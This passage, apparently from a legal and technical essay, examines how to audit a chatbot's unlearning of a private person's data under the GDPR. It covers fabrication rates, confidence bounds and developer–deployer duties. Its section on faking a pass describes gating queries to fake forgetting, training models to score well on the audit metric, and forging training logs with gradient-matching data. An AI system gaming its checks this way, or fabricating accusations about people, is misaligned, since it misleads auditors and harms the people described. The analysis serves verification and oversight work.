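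The auditor also needs a control group, because if the model invents facts about everyone, the erasure may not be why it invents them about Lindqvist. The auditor could start with ten invented dentists in similar towns, after searching to make sure that no real dentist has any of the names. Any biography the model supplies for them is a fabrication. However, these names will probably understate how often the model fabricates, because Anthropic's work on Claude suggests that a familiar name can switch off a refusal, and invented names are unfamiliar. Ten real volunteers with about as much online presence as Lindqvist, none of whom has requested erasure, would make a fairer comparison. Including Lindqvist, the test would cover 21 names and require 300 × 2 × 21 = 12,600 conversations, which software can run.

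If the company gives the auditor access to the model's probabilities, the auditor can run a more sensitive test. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) ranked the true value of a fact against false alternatives across many wordings of a prompt. He tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found more memorisation in larger models and for people with a larger web presence. An auditor could compare the true year of Lindqvist's bankruptcy with ten other years. If the true year came first under most wordings, the model would probably still hold a trace of it, even if the chatbot always abstained.

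### Three separate scores

The auditor should report reproduction, fabrication and abstention separately, since a single pass mark could hide a bad result in one behind good results in the others. One reply can also count twice, for instance by giving the true bankruptcy and adding an invented conviction. Suppose the conversations with search off produce these results:

| | Lindqvist, 300 conversations | Ten invented names, 3,000 conversations |
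|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the bankruptcy | 2 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Fabricated something | 45 (15%) | 120 (4%) |
| Abstained, including after the follow-up | 240 (80%) | 2,850 (95%) |

The two reproductions need a closer look, because a model may simply guess that a person with money troubles went bankrupt. If it also gave the right year and court, it probably still retains information from the notice.

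The model fabricates about Lindqvist 11 percentage points more often than about a stranger. Assuming the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is about 7 to 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fabrication rate for the volunteers would help to explain the gap. If it is also 15%, the model handles slightly familiar names badly in general. If it is 4%, the company's unlearning becomes the main suspected cause.

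The excess over the volunteers is relevant to whether the company chose a bad method under Article 25. The 15% itself matters for accuracy, and the company can't excuse it by showing that its model is just as unreliable about everyone else.

A person should read the answers that decide the result. The refusal detector that Gu and colleagues used had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. A checking program with the same rate would wrongly flag about seven answers in 300, more than the three that a true rate of 1% would produce.

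### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor finds no fabrications in 300 conversations. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an auditor finds no fabrications in 300 trials, they can be 95% confident that the fabrication rate is below about 1%. When no fabrications are found, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. One fabrication in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

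If users ask 10,000 questions a year, a false-answer rate of 1% would mean 100 false answers. Those questions could all be about one fairly prominent person, or about 200 private people, with 50 questions about each. The auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a false answer to show, with the same confidence, that the model would give no more than one a year on average.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 conversations are independent, but they aren't, because they are all versions of the same 12 questions. If the model tends to treat ten wordings of a question alike, the 300 conversations may contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, which would raise the upper limit to about 9.5%. More paraphrases help the auditor find weak spots, but new kinds of question add more statistical evidence. Real users will also ask things that the auditor didn't think of.

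A company might prefer to ask one question about each of 300 people who requested erasure, but that would estimate the group's average rate of false answers and reveal very little about Lindqvist. In a group of 10,000, an average rate of 1% could mean occasional false answers about everyone or constant false answers about 100 people. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies a similar mistake in tests of privacy leakage, where evaluating random samples tends to understate the leakage because models memorise some records more than others. The auditor should thoroughly test the model's answers about some individuals, especially those with rare names or serious accusations against them.

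### What rate could be a reasonable step?

The GDPR does not set an acceptable error rate. A single rate for all errors would be a mistake, because an invented criminal conviction harms a person far more than a wrong job title.

When a model states a wrong job or town for someone, the company might have a fair defence if the model fabricated such details no more often about people who had requested erasure than about the volunteers, and if no workable method would make fabrication much rarer. The company should have to compare methods before relying on the second condition. A fabrication rate that was reasonable last year could become unreasonable once a better method was available at modest cost.

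For accusations of crime, a 1% rate is much too high. If 3,000 independent trials produced no accusations, that would put the rate below about 0.1%, which still allows ten accusations a year if people ask 10,000 questions a year. With 30,000 clean trials, the limit would fall to one a year. Testing at that scale is affordable if software screens the answers and people read only those that might contain an accusation. The sourcing rule would also help, because the system could require a source that clearly identifies the person before it mentions any crime.

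Acceptable average results do not excuse a company from acting on a specific complaint. Once Lindqvist has shown the company that its chatbot falsely calls her a fraudster, the accuracy principle requires the company to deal with that statement without delay. The auditor should then repeat the questions that produced the statement, along with paraphrases, after every update to the model.

### How a company could fake a pass

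Questioning a model isn't enough to prove that the company has changed its weights. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two ways to cheat tests based only on outputs. They worked with image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "cat". To fake the removal of a whole category, they retrained only the last step of the network, which turns its internal features into an answer. To fake the removal of individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and put a gate in front of it that detected pictures on the deletion list and returned the kind of answer the model gives for pictures it never trained on.

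Output tests accepted these fakes about 97% of the time. A company could fool an auditor the same way by detecting questions about Lindqvist and politely declining to answer them. That might be enough to protect her from false answers, but it would be no evidence that her data had been erased.

Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the network's internal activations before and after the claimed removal. They measure four kinds of change and require at least two to stand out. They make the same comparison for similar pictures that the company was supposed to keep, so a general change in the model doesn't count as forgetting. This check judged claims correctly about 95% to 99% of the time and rejected more than 99% of the fake ones. It assumes that the auditor sees activations from the model the company actually submitted, and they did not test it on language models.

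Tiwary and colleagues propose evidence suited to language models. For a passage y given in answer to a question x, they compute the average gap

G = average over tokens t of [log p_0(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p_u(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where p_0 is the original model's probability for each token and p_u the unlearned model's. If the original gave every token of Lindqvist's notice a probability of 0.5 and the new model gives it 0.005, the gap is ln 100, or about 4.6. If a retained notice about somebody else falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, its gap is 0.02. A clear separation between removed and retained passages shows that the company changed the model's treatment of the right data. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods for this separation, for forgetting, for keeping other knowledge and for hiding who had asked for deletion. None did well on all four.

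Their own remedy shows how easily a good score can mislead. Where the gap is too small, they train the model to widen it, so the audit then measures what the training targeted. When answering, they let the original model write a draft, reject the draft if its gap is too large, and try again without the offending words. This improves the scores, but the original weights still contain the person's data and remain in use, so the German authorities would presumably regard the method as a filter.

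Training records might seem safer evidence than answers. The company could show the auditor a log of the text it used at each step, with Lindqvist's notice missing. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, explain how someone could forge such a log. Each piece of training text pushes the weights in a certain direction, called its gradient. The forger looks for different data x̃ whose push at that step is nearly the same as that of the notice x*:

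‖∇f(w; x*) − ∇f(w; x̃)‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the training loss, w the weights, and ε the error the forger can tolerate. If the company writes x̃ into the log in place of x*, replaying the training produces almost the same model, and the company appears to have trained it without the notice. The company has an obvious motive to do this, since forging may cost almost nothing compared with retraining and leaves a good model unchanged.

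Dixit and colleagues prove that suitable replacements are rare. Under certain assumptions, the volume of the set containing them shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 10, that factor is 10⁻¹⁰, so picking data at random would almost never produce a match. A forger can search for one deliberately, but it would probably look unlike normal training data, so statistical tests on the log could expose it. That is encouraging, but the proof treats data as points in a continuous space, and text consists of separate tokens. The auditor would also need the log and the training files. Dixit and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that nobody can realistically prove a data point's absence without outside scrutiny, such as an audit.

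*TrustErase* (2026) goes further and proposes that an independent verification authority carry out the initial training, then certify each later removal. A leading AI company seems unlikely to hand over its training to such an authority. Giving an auditor secure access to the weights before and after a removal is more realistic.

### Harm from comparing the two models

That access also creates a danger, because to show that it has removed the bankruptcy, the company has to keep the old model, which still contains it. The company could argue that the exception for legal claims lets it keep a locked copy until any dispute is over, but it should delete the copy after that.

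Anyone else who obtains both the old and new models can compare them. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) shows that this can make the deleted text much easier to extract, even if the company retrained from scratch without it. People may already have saved the old model if the company published its weights, or saved its output probabilities if the company offered them to customers. In experiments with a small language model, *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that comparing the versions revealed more about the removed data than querying the old model alone.

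Deleting one person's data can also expose someone else's. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) use the median as a simple example in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. Suppose a website publishes the median debt of five people, who owe €20,000, €30,000, €40,000, €50,000 and €60,000. The median is €40,000. The person who owes €60,000 has her record deleted, and the site recalculates the median, taking the lower of the two middle values. The site now publishes €30,000, revealing the exact debt of another person who had nothing to do with the deletion.

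The median may seem an unfair example, because an exact median reveals somebody's value even before a deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a harder case, using a calculation that an organisation could publish once with strong privacy protection. An attacker who controls a few records can eventually reconstruct almost the entire dataset by having those records deleted one at a time and looking at the result after each perfect recalculation. The researchers designed the calculation to allow this attack, and nobody has shown that it works on a commercial chatbot. But *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities* found that privacy worsened for many retained records after unlearning in an image model.

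These results are another reason not to make the retrained reference the legal standard, because a company could match it perfectly and still expose other people. Cohen and colleagues propose that someone who sees the first model and then requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first model and the deleted records already reveal. A regulator could move towards this standard by keeping before-and-after comparisons confidential. Removing many people's data in one update would probably also make it harder to link a change to any one person.

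### Who should have to prove what?

The company should carry most of the burden of proof because it has the weights, training files and logs, and can easily question its own model. Lindqvist has none of this. CNIL accepts that a developer may ask people for the prompts they think reveal their data. Asking is useful, but requiring the prompts is unfair, because Lindqvist may never see the conversation in which her bankruptcy came up.

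A person who requests erasure should have to prove her identity, describe the data she wants removed and, if she disputes one of the model's answers, provide any evidence she can reasonably obtain that it is false. The company should then run the test and give her the results. CNIL already expects companies to provide examples of outputs that contain the person's data. If the company can't tell whether the model memorised the data, CNIL recommends telling her so.

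The company will rightly object that no number of questions can prove a model will never mention the bankruptcy. It should therefore have to prove something measurable, such as a reproduction rate below a stated limit, and provide internal evidence that the weights have changed. Small developers could use a shared test run by a regulator or an industry body, though Magnussen and Böhme point out that no such test exists yet for accuracy about people.

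### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

The company that trains a model often isn't the one that shows its answers to users. Suppose Lindqvist wants to rent a larger surgery, and a letting agency checks her using an assistant that combines the AI company's model with the agency's own tenant files. The assistant reports that she was convicted of fraud.

The accusation may come from the model or from a file about another tenant with a similar name. Asking the question again with the files disconnected would help to show which. If the accusation still appears, the developer has to fix it. If it appears only with the files connected, the agency should first check its records and how the assistant matches names. This fits CNIL's view that whoever connected the documents should be responsible for them.

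Developers should be responsible for the training files, the weights and the choice of unlearning method. They should also publish their fabrication rates for private people, tell deployers about erasures, and supply updated models. CNIL has promised separate guidance on how developers and deployers should share responsibility.

Deployers choose what a model is used for, which largely determines how much harm its errors can do. A false accusation matters more in a tenant check than in a tool for writing birthday poems. An agency that screens tenants should therefore test the assistant with the instructions and documents it uses in practice, and a human should verify any accusation before anyone acts on it. The EDPB already expects deployers to assess whether the developer trained the model lawfully, in more detail if their own use is riskier. It would make sense to require more thorough accuracy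 tests for riskier uses too.

The member states' position on the Digital Omnibus would make the deployer's role more explicit. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would let companies rely on legitimate interests both to develop and to operate an AI system. Under the current Article 21, an agency that relied on that basis would have to answer Lindqvist's objection itself rather than just refer her to the developer.

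She shouldn't have to work out which company caused the error before either will help her. Whichever company receives her complaint should stop its own system from repeating the accusation, pass on the evidence and tell her who is dealing with the rest. If they are joint controllers, the GDPR already lets her exercise her rights against either. Otherwise, their contract should require them to cooperate, because the agency can't retrain the model and the developer may not be able to see the agency's files.
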